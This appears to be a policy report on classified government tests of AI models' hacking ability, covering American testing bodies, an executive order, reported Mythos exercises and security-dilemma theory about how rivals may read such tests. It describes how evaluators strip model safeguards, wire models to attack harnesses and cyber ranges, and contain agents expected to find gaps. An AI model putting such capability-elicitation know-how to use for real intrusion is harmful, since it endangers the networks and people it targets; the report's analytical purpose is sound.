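# Could secret AI tests be mistaken for weapons programmes? Classified evaluations, foreign perceptions and ways to reduce the risk

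## What is a classified AI evaluation, and who runs one?

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the model tasks under fixed conditions and compare the results with a standard they chose beforehand. Companies run these tests on their own models before release, and since 2023 governments have run them too. Governments mostly test frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and their main worry is whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

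A classified AI evaluation is a test of an AI model in which a government keeps the tasks, methods or results secret. There are good reasons for the secrecy, but it can cause misunderstandings between states. To find out whether a model can break into a power company, testers have to let it try to break into something built like one, usually with the model's safety features off and sometimes with an intelligence agency taking part. A foreign government that learned only this might conclude that the testers were preparing an attack. How likely that mistake is, and how a testing government could make it less likely, depend first on what happens in these tests and who runs them.

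Agencies also run secret tests to find out whether AI models suit their own work. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips to check models for uses such as satellite tasking, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. This is acceptance testing, whereas the evaluations this report covers measure how much a model could do in anybody's hands, including an attacker's.

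### How a cyber test works

No government is known to have published a full account of a classified cyber test, but American officials have confirmed a few of the steps. The best guide to the other steps is unclassified testing, whose practitioners describe their methods openly, though it is an inference that classified tests work in much the same way.

Evaluators first need a model, preferably an unreleased one, because a warning is most useful before release. The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Each result applies only to the version tested, so evaluators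 have to test again if the developer trains the model further.

A model's safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, which is the step that looks worst from outside. When a model refuses to write an exploit (a working method or program that uses a software flaw to gain access or control), evaluators learn that its safeguards work but not whether it could have written the exploit. They want to know because users sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, and a thief who copied the model could train them away.

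A language model on its own only produces text. To test how well it can hack, evaluators connect it to a program, often called a harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the model finishes or runs out of time or computing power. The harness lets the model use the same tools as a human intruder, such as a command line, a network scanner and software for taking programs apart. A poorly built harness, or too little time or computing power, makes a capable model look harmless, so careful evaluators work hard to get the best performance they can from the model.

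The tools also make containment necessary. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise testers to discard infrastructure after one use, let the agent reach only addresses on an approved list, and expect it to find any gap they leave.

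The tasks range from small to large. In a small one, the evaluators plant a flaw in a piece of software and hide a secret string behind it, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. A large one takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks can run without touching real systems. There the model might have to enter through a faulty web server, steal a password, use it to reach a second machine, gain administrator rights and take over the computer that controls a piece of equipment.

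Some secret tests go beyond the test range. In June 2026 an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems during an exercise the company held with American intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the model broke into "almost all" of those systems within hours. The first claim rests on a single anonymous official, and the evidence for the second is weaker still, a remark that the head of the NSA reportedly made. Either way, the exercise seems to have run the model against real networks, though they were the testers' own.

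Scoring a model is difficult. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attack on the range has twelve stages and the model makes ten attempts. It completes seven stages on average and the full chain twice, an end-to-end success rate of 20%. Ten attempts are so few that this result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Even a low true rate can be dangerous if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that gets in one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in fifty tries. The formula overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and a defender may well notice the first few. But it shows why evaluators argue about the threshold, the score above which a model counts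 as dangerous, which someone has to choose because the data alone don't determine it.

Finally, the evaluators report their results. They tell the developer enough to improve the product and tell other agencies what the model can do. The public may get a summary or nothing.

### What stays secret

The classified parts of a test fall under different kinds of secrecy, and officials have not explained their reasons for each, so most of the reasons below are inferences.

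The tasks are the most obvious thing to classify, because if they leaked, they could end up in the next model's training data, and the score would then measure memory. Tasks that intelligence officers write may also reveal how those officers break into networks themselves. Details of real vulnerabilities need protection for a more urgent reason, which is that intruders can exploit a published flaw until someone repairs it. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it. Taken together, the results would rank the best available hacking tools and show what American defenders cannot yet stop.

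Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. An unreleased model is its developer's most valuable property, so a developer that hands one over will want terms on who may see and copy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the model details and test results that accumulate in government systems are themselves a target.

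### The American testers

The oldest part of the American arrangement still running is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in June 2025) set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and run joint exercises on nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

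The NSA, one of the taskforce's members, collects signals intelligence as well as protecting government systems, and its director also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The Energy Department, another member, includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal and runs its own AI tests. It makes sense to include such bodies, because few people outside them know what a dangerous answer would look like, but it means that the United States openly put its weapons experts and its testers on one taskforce.

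On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, allow evaluators from across the government to take part, and permit testing in classified environments. NIST announced only that the agreements "support" such testing, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments". It is not public how many of the 40-odd evaluations were classified.

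Besides working on safety, CAISI assesses foreign competition. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims of the agreements. Before the May agreements, CAISI had examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that it lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW. A Chinese reader could fairly see CAISI as both a safety office and a way for the United States to measure its competitors.

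Four weeks later, responsibility shifted towards the intelligence agencies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to carry out two tasks.

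The first was to set up a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how advanced AI models' cyber skills are, and to define the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

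The second was to design a voluntary framework with the companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order's text places the 30 days before this first release to selected outsiders, although accounts of the order often describe them as a window before public release.

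Section 3 does not authorise a licence or permit requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, dangerous models will therefore be missed if major developers stay away, the agencies define the category too narrowly, or 30 days prove too short. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta had still not joined the government's voluntary review in late June, when the White House was pressing it to sign. But the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service contrasts with the order's lighter approach. A company that has watched this happen may feel less free to decline an invitation.

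The Congressional Research Service reads the order as directing agencies to assess how advanced models might serve "both defensive and offensive cyber operations". The order itself uses only the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities", and the purposes stated around it are defensive. If analysts who advise Congress read the order as covering both, a foreign ministry could reasonably do the same.

### After the August deadline

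The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finished the framework, and an official told reporters that it had met the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start to use the framework (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Trump had ordered a classified benchmarking process, but nothing in Section 3 requires the voluntary framework to be secret. Withholding it was a separate decision, which the White House could reverse without revealing any test tasks.

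The best evidence of the programme's progress comes from the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had supplied an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* concluded that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or security testing on classified networks, and these would look quite different to an outsider. The White House had also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including by removing their safeguards.

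In October the central term still had no public definition. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Her concern was domestic credibility, but the arrangement also leaves foreign governments with only the NSA's word to rely on.

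The NSA's budget is secret, and no confirmed figure for its spending on these tests is public. The order provided no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have. In May 2026 a shortage of advanced chips on classified cloud networks was also keeping the NSA, the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. CAISI's funding is small, at $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report that N+ published as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. By the time of that report, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office had already queried the lack of published findings.

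Two later developments can confuse readers of the documents. In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which did not change the legal definition, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the documents on testing predate the change and use the old name. The second development is a voluntary accord on internal controls that six companies signed with the White House. In December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will work under the companies' own arrangements and have no announced role in the classified tests.

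### Britain and China

Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to N+, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would make it about $80 million a year. Like CAISI, it works by agreement with developers, and Reuters reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with it at about the time of the American deal. It publishes much of its work, but the public record does not cover its work with the British intelligence services or the results it withholds.

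British testing of American models also depends on American permission. IBTimes UK reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, cutting off government agencies in Britain and other close allies without warning. That outlet is not a strong source for the details, but Defense One separately describes an export-control dispute that temporarily cut off even parts of the NSA. It says the administration has since lifted the restrictions.

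Much less is public about China. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The published criteria deal largely with what the chatbot may say. No official account of a classified Chinese test of hacking or nuclear ability is publicly known, but this does not show that China runs none, because tests kept fully secret would leave no public record.

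### Evaluation, use and weapons development

Evaluation, operational use and weapons development differ in purpose and output. In an evaluation, staff measure what a model can do against a test target and produce a score. In operational use, an agency uses the model for its own missions, such as repairing its networks or spying on those of others. In weapons development, engineers build an attack tool for a particular target, check that it is reliable and store it for later use. One model and one team could do all three, and material can pass from one activity to the next. If a test reveals an unknown software flaw, for example, evaluators can record it, defenders can repair it and exploit developers can build on it. The NSA reportedly already goes beyond evaluation, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks as well as to test American defences. American policy does not keep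 the activities far apart either. Three days after ordering the classified tests, Trump signed a second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

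## Why could a rival take a defensive test for offensive preparation?

When a government secretly tests how well an AI model can hack, a foreign government has to guess why. It has little evidence to go on, because evaluation, use and weapons development overlap. International relations scholars call the resulting problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other state responds.

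John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He starts from the premise that states have no authority above them. Groups with nobody to protect them worry that their neighbours will attack, so they gather power. Their neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to worry about. This can happen even if nobody wants a war.

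Herz thought the security dilemma was as old as human society. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why it is sometimes severe and sometimes mild. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a fleet before the First World War, British ministers called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked the threat the Royal Navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

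Governments make this worse when they assume everyone knows they are peaceful, because they then take any objection as a sign of guilt. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that a nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally agreed that only burglars need fear a law against burglary. An official who answered foreign complaints by saying that only attackers need fear a defensive AI test would make the same mistake.

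### Jervis's two variables

One variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to wait, which mostly affects crises. When offence has the advantage, waiting for clear evidence is dangerous, so a state acts on ambiguous evidence.

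The other variable is distinguishability, meaning how well an outsider can tell defensive activity from offensive activity by observing it. Jervis gives this variable more weight, arguing that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, whereas a visible difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and they get a warning when a state starts to buy offensive weapons.

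Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars argued about whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, said it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that practical people could see that many weapons were clearly one or the other, even without an exact dividing line. A fortress, for instance, cannot be used to invade another country, though it can shelter troops who will.

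Together the variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma operates, but states can react slowly and with restraint |
| **Outsiders can tell offence from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get warning of attack | Doubly stable |

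Jervis's closest example of the doubly dangerous world is Europe before 1914. Trenches and machine guns had in fact given the defence a huge advantage, but most decision-makers believed that attackers had the advantage, and acted on that belief. A rival's reaction to an AI test will likewise depend on what it believes AI can do for attackers, even if that belief is wrong.

### Where AI evaluation fits

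Jervis's scheme predates the testing of language models, so placing AI evaluations in it requires inference. A secret hacking test seems at first to belong in his doubly dangerous world.

A familiar argument in computer security is that attackers have the advantage because they need to get into only one machine, while defenders have to protect them all. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three reasons why AI could increase this advantage. First, the best models are expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford them across a whole network, while an attacker can afford to use them against a small part of it. Second, AI systems may eventually carry out entire attacks at machine speed, without waiting for people. Third, AI makes mistakes, which matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral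 damage than to a defender who has to keep a hospital running.

Jervis discusses a Cold War case in which defensive research was hard to distinguish from offensive preparation. Missile submarines were valuable to both superpowers because the other side could not easily find them, so research into finding submarines looked like preparation to destroy the other side's means of retaliation. A peaceful state could in principle show restraint by giving up that research. But it also had an innocent reason to continue, because it could not be confident that its own submarines were safe unless it knew how the other side might find them, and learning that required the same research. A hacking test raises the same problem, since evaluators find out what an intruder could do with a model by having the model intrude.

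The methods can also help an attacker directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that some evaluations specify techniques for getting a model to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks, and that a good measure of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build it a target.

There are good arguments against reading a test this way. The same paper notes that evaluations mostly assess systems rather than improve them, so states are unlikely to advance frontier AI by cooperating on evaluations. A test score also falls well short of a usable weapon, because an attack on a real power company requires knowledge of its network, a way in that still works on the day, and someone's decision to use it.

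The offensive advantage is also uncertain. Withers calls the balance between offence and defence "not predetermined" and judges that AI had on the whole helped defenders up to the time he wrote. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly because a sophisticated attack took months of planning and thousands of hours of work. He expected capable AI to remove that limit, which is already weakening if the 2026 reports about Mythos are even roughly right.

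Jervis's definition also fits the subject imperfectly, because hackers can't occupy territory. He argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that states that can survive an attack can wait and see. Most cyberattacks do not threaten a state's survival, so rivals should be calmer about an ambiguous test, unless they think the target could be their warning systems or the command of their nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. With less time, a leader has less chance to check an alarming interpretation.

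On balance, AI evaluation sits in the upper row of the table, somewhere between the two columns. Outsiders fairly clearly have trouble telling a defensive test from an offensive one. How far AI favours attackers is much less certain, but this affects how strongly a rival reacts more than whether it misreads the test. Withers recommends stronger government evaluation of AI hacking ability to keep the balance from shifting towards attackers. A government could follow that advice for wholly defensive reasons and still alarm its rivals.

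### Telling military from civilian use

Jervis distinguishes between attack and defence. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead examine how the distinction between military and civilian uses of a technology affects the chances of arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory has two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing a military or a civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, close inspection is dangerous for the host, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. States can usually manage one of these problems. When both are severe, any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals too much. Vaynman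 and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Rockets show how a visible difference between military and civilian versions can make arms control easier. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, with inspections of both missile and space-launch sites because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. Moscow refused the inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits.

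A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and commercial users relied on satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States regarded the Shuttle as civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it.

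Nuclear technology falls in between. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear facilities are separate from most of the economy and most of the armed forces, so a state that lets inspectors in reveals little else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes nuclear technology as separable, because reactors burn low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The two works are compatible, because inspectors inside a plant can measure this difference in materials even though the plants look alike.

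No one has found an AI equivalent of the uranium enrichment level. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone and expect military AI to join them, because any sign of its purpose would lie deep inside the software and because armies and companies will use AI in so much of what they do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable".

That is too strong for this question, and Simon's reply to Madariaga suggests why. Even if a model is not inherently military or civilian, people can use it in different ways. A team that reports every flaw it finds to the software's maker behaves differently from one that keeps them to itself. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone.

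Vaynman and Volpe's theory also needs adapting before it applies to classified tests. A rival that learns of the NSA's involvement already knows that the work isn't purely civilian. It needs to know whether the government work is defensive, which is Jervis's question, and answering it raises the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But they study treaties that limit weapons, where a state that cheats undetected could gain a military advantage. Reassuring a rival about a test is a smaller task and may take less evidence.

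### What secrecy hides

Outsiders often judge a state's intentions by looking for things a peaceful state would not need. Jervis gives the example of Neville Chamberlain. When Mussolini told him in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

Anyone trying to reason like this about an AI test would want to know what the cyber range imitates. A copy of the tester's own electricity grid suggests defence and a copy of a rival's suggests attack, though plants in many countries use the same makes of controller. They would also want to know what happens to the flaws the model finds, including whether the testers delete working exploits after scoring them or pass them to a unit that attacks foreign networks. The choice of models matters too, because a defender has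 reason to test every model an intruder might use, including weak and foreign ones, whereas an attacker cares mostly about the best model it can get.

Classification hides all of this. Outsiders can still see, or learn from leaks, that an intelligence agency is involved, that the developer has removed the model's safeguards and that the results are secret. Offensive and defensive programmes share these features, so outsiders see the alarming parts of a defensive test but almost nothing that would explain them.

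A rival can take secrecy itself as evidence of offensive intent. Jervis observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he quotes a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper's claim that anyone who carries a concealed knife has prepared for murder. A secret collection of exploits resembles that knife, because an exploit stops working once the software's owner learns of the flaw and repairs it. But defenders also have to keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, and a rival who sees only the secrecy can't tell whether a repair is coming.

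Jervis argues that states underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that regards its own hacking as limited and justified will see little reason for anyone to build elaborate defences against it. It will look for another explanation of the tests, which makes it more likely to mistake them for offensive preparation.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a rival could infer from a secret test and what could change its mind.

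Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain AI programme is offensive. It then discovers that the programme includes a secret hacking test. The rival believes it would see such a test with probability 0.9 if the programme were offensive and 0.8 if it were defensive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 32.5%

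The belief barely moves, because both kinds of programme would run the test.

Now the rival has to decide whether to prepare for an attack. If it prepares, it loses 1 unit whether the programme is offensive or defensive. If it doesn't, it loses 10 units if the programme is offensive and nothing if it is defensive. To keep the example simple, preparation prevents the whole 10-unit loss. The expected loss from not preparing is 10 times the probability that the programme is offensive, so the rival prepares whenever that probability is above 10%.

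At 32.5%, the rival prepares, but it would also have prepared at 30%, before it knew about the test. Its decision comes from its earlier suspicion and the size of the possible loss, and the test adds almost nothing. A rival that started at 5% would have risen to about 5.6% and not prepared. Discovering the test changes a rival's decision only if the rival was already close to its threshold. If the loss from being unprepared were 3.2 instead of 10, the threshold would be 31.25%, and news of the test would push the rival's estimate above it. If the loss were 3, the threshold would be 33.3% and the rival would wait, which illustrates Jervis's point about resilient states.

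Suppose next that the testing government offers a reassurance. The rival thinks a defensive programme could give it 90% of the time, but an offensive one only 40%. A second reassurance has the same probabilities and is independent of the first, so an offensive programme that faked one would find the other no easier to fake.

| What the rival has learned | Probability of an offensive programme | Does it prepare? |
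|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test | 30% | Yes |
| There is a secret test | 32.5% | Yes |
| One reassurance | 17.6% | Yes |
| Two independent reassurances | 8.7% | No |

One reassurance cuts the rival's suspicion nearly in half but doesn't change its behaviour. A government that saw no result might conclude that reassurance is pointless or that the rival was never sincere, even though it was halfway to changing the rival's behaviour.

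The result depends mostly on the assumed 40% chance that an offensive programme could give the same reassurance. If that chance were 80%, the rival would need thirteen independent reassurances before its belief that the programme was offensive fell below 10%. If it were 20%, a single reassurance would lower that belief to about 9.7%. Reassurance works only if an offensive programme would find it hard to imitate. An attacker could easily issue a press release calling its tests defensive. Reporting valuable flaws to the companies that can repair them is harder to fake, because an attacker who does so loses the use of them, although it could report the minor ones and keep the best. Governments also have good reason to keep some of the most convincing evidence secret.

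The independence of statements is just as easy to overestimate. A second statement from the same agency adds little evidence, because an agency willing to mislead in the first would also mislead in the second. So the probability would stay near 17.6%, and the rival would keep preparing.

Making reassurance normal also has a drawback. Once a rival expects defensive programmes to offer it, silence becomes suspicious, whereas silence means little where nobody offers reassurance. On the same numbers, an offensive programme fails to give the reassurance 60% of the time and a defensive one 10% of the time, so its absence would raise the rival's belief that the programme is offensive from 32.5% to about 74%.

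### Error, recognition and accusation

When a foreign government calls a test offensive, at least three different things could be going on.

The rival's analysts may sincerely but wrongly believe that the programme exists to prepare attacks. This is misperception in the strict sense, and better information can correct it if that information is hard to fake.

The rival may instead have recognised, correctly, that the results can serve both defence and attack. Its analysts might accept that the testers want to protect their own networks and still observe that a ranking of models by hacking skill, or a file of working exploits, would be useful to the testers' colleagues who carry out attacks. More information about the testers' motives won't reassure these analysts much, because they are worried about how the results could be used. Changes in handling might help, such as limits on who receives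 the results and how long anyone keeps the exploits.

A government may also make the accusation without believing it, or without caring whether it is true, to embarrass the tester, justify a programme of its own or win over other countries. No evidence will satisfy such a government, but evidence may still persuade the other countries.

These three are hard to tell apart from outside, and a government may use the same words in each case. Its actions are a better guide. A government that is really afraid will spend money on defence, raise the matter privately as well as in public, and ask questions whose answers could change its mind. One that is seeking advantage will prefer to make the charge in public, and may keep repeating it after receiving a good answer. These signs are imperfect, because a government can believe a charge and also enjoy making it, and its diplomats and intelligence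 analysts may disagree. Whether any foreign government has described AI hacking tests as offensive work is a separate, factual question.

### Is the rival mistaken at all?

The rival in the worked example prepares without making any mistake. It thinks the programme is probably defensive, but a one-in-three chance of a large loss is worth insuring against.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's theory, Charles Glaser stresses that the dilemma gives a rational basis for spirals of competition between states that want only security, even when neither side is paranoid or badly informed. If he is right, rivals could keep arming even after a testing government had corrected every factual error they held, which is a serious objection to describing the whole problem as one of misreading.

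The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to find weaknesses in foreign networks, which gives the objection some support. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that what the NSA learns from testing may help its hackers.

A rival that calls a testing programme "offensive" may mean that the results could help an attacker, that the programme exists to prepare attacks, or that an attack is coming. The first claim will often be true, but each of the others needs more evidence than the one before it. Defensive and offensive programmes look alike, so a rival is wrong to conclude from appearance alone that a programme is meant to help an attacker. This mistake matters because a state that expects an attack soon may feel it has to act first, whereas one that expects misuse some day has time to repair its networks.

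A rival can also overestimate how much a test helps prepare an attack. Somebody who hears that a model took over a simulated power station may think the testers have a weapon ready for use, when they have only a score and exploits for machines they built themselves.

Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressor for a state that only wants security. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma so well that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. A rival that assumed every secret programme was defensive would eventually be wrong about one, so testers can't reasonably ask for that much trust.

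The testing government cannot end a rival's justified fear by explaining its present motives. Leaders change, as Jervis points out, and no government can bind its successors. A later government would inherit any working exploits the testers had stored and be free to use them. Deleting the exploits and getting the flaws repaired would leave less to inherit, and a rival that could confirm this would have less reason to be afraid.

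## Have tests of AI hacking ability been read as offensive work?

No government is publicly known to have called another state's classified AI evaluation an offensive programme. Chinese and Russian officials have complained about AI models, the companies that supply them to armed forces, and hacking operations that they accuse the United States of planning or carrying out. But in the best-documented case of such an evaluation, the NSA reportedly went from testing a model on its own systems to exploring its use in attacks within about two months, which a foreign analyst who already distrusted the tests would take as confirmation.

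### What a test leaves behind

How much a cyber test could help an attacker depends on what the evaluators gave the model to attack. If they planted the flaw themselves, the exploit is useless elsewhere, because no other machine has that flaw. If they used old software with a publicly known flaw, the exploit works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, and attackers could probably have found an exploit already. If the model discovers a flaw in current software, other copies of the program have it too, and the evaluators may be the only people who know about it until they tell the maker.

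Some tests do use current software. Украина.ру's *Проект Mythos* (2026), a commentary on a Russian state-owned site, reports that Anthropic's Mythos caused 595 crashes in programs from OSS-Fuzz, a large collection of open-source software, and took full control of the running program in ten fully updated targets. An earlier Anthropic model caused only one moderately serious crash. Besides measuring ability, the test gave whoever ran it the beginnings of ten exploits for software that other people use.

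Evaluators also learn how to direct the model, including which instructions and tools work, how much computing time to allow and when a person should step in. They keep this knowledge after the flaws are repaired, so a rival who could confirm that the testers had reported every flaw would still face a team that knew how to get the most out of the model.

| What a test can leave behind | Could an attacker reuse it? | What makes it useless |
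|---|---|---|
| An exploit for a planted flaw | Only as practice | It never worked outside the test |
| An undisclosed flaw in real software | Yes, wherever that software runs | The maker repairs it and owners install the repair |
| A working exploit for a real flaw | Yes, often after adapting it to the target's version and settings | The same repair |
| A tested way of directing the model | Yes, against many targets | New models and defences, gradually |

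An attack requires access to a real network and knowledge of it, and a simulated range provides neither. The attacker also needs servers that hide the attack's origin and code that evades active defenders, who are absent from many ranges. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges shows how specific this work can be. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges of the type Iran used. The equipment in that weapons test would have revealed the intended target.

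Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when a model finds flaws. In OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, Emilio Iasiello argues that attackers do, because organisations already have more known flaws than they can repair. But the browser maker Mozilla used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, and attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has updated the browser. Iasiello's argument holds best for hospitals, factories and other places that are slow to install repairs.

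### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applied the security dilemma to computer networks in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). He argues that a serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare, because the attackers have to enter the target's network, learn how it works and remain hidden. A state that wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

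A state that has no wish to attack may also break into a rival's network. From inside, it can see which tools the rival's hackers are building and whom they plan to target, and prepare its own defences. Buchanan draws on leaked NSA documents about one such operation, in which the agency got into machines that Chinese hackers were using and learned what they were seeking.

A state that discovers an intruder can't tell whether the intruder came to watch or to attack. Both kinds of intrusion begin the same way, and an intruder who came to watch could later use the same access to do damage. Buchanan concludes that the state will tend to assume the worst and see even a defensive intrusion as preparation for attack.

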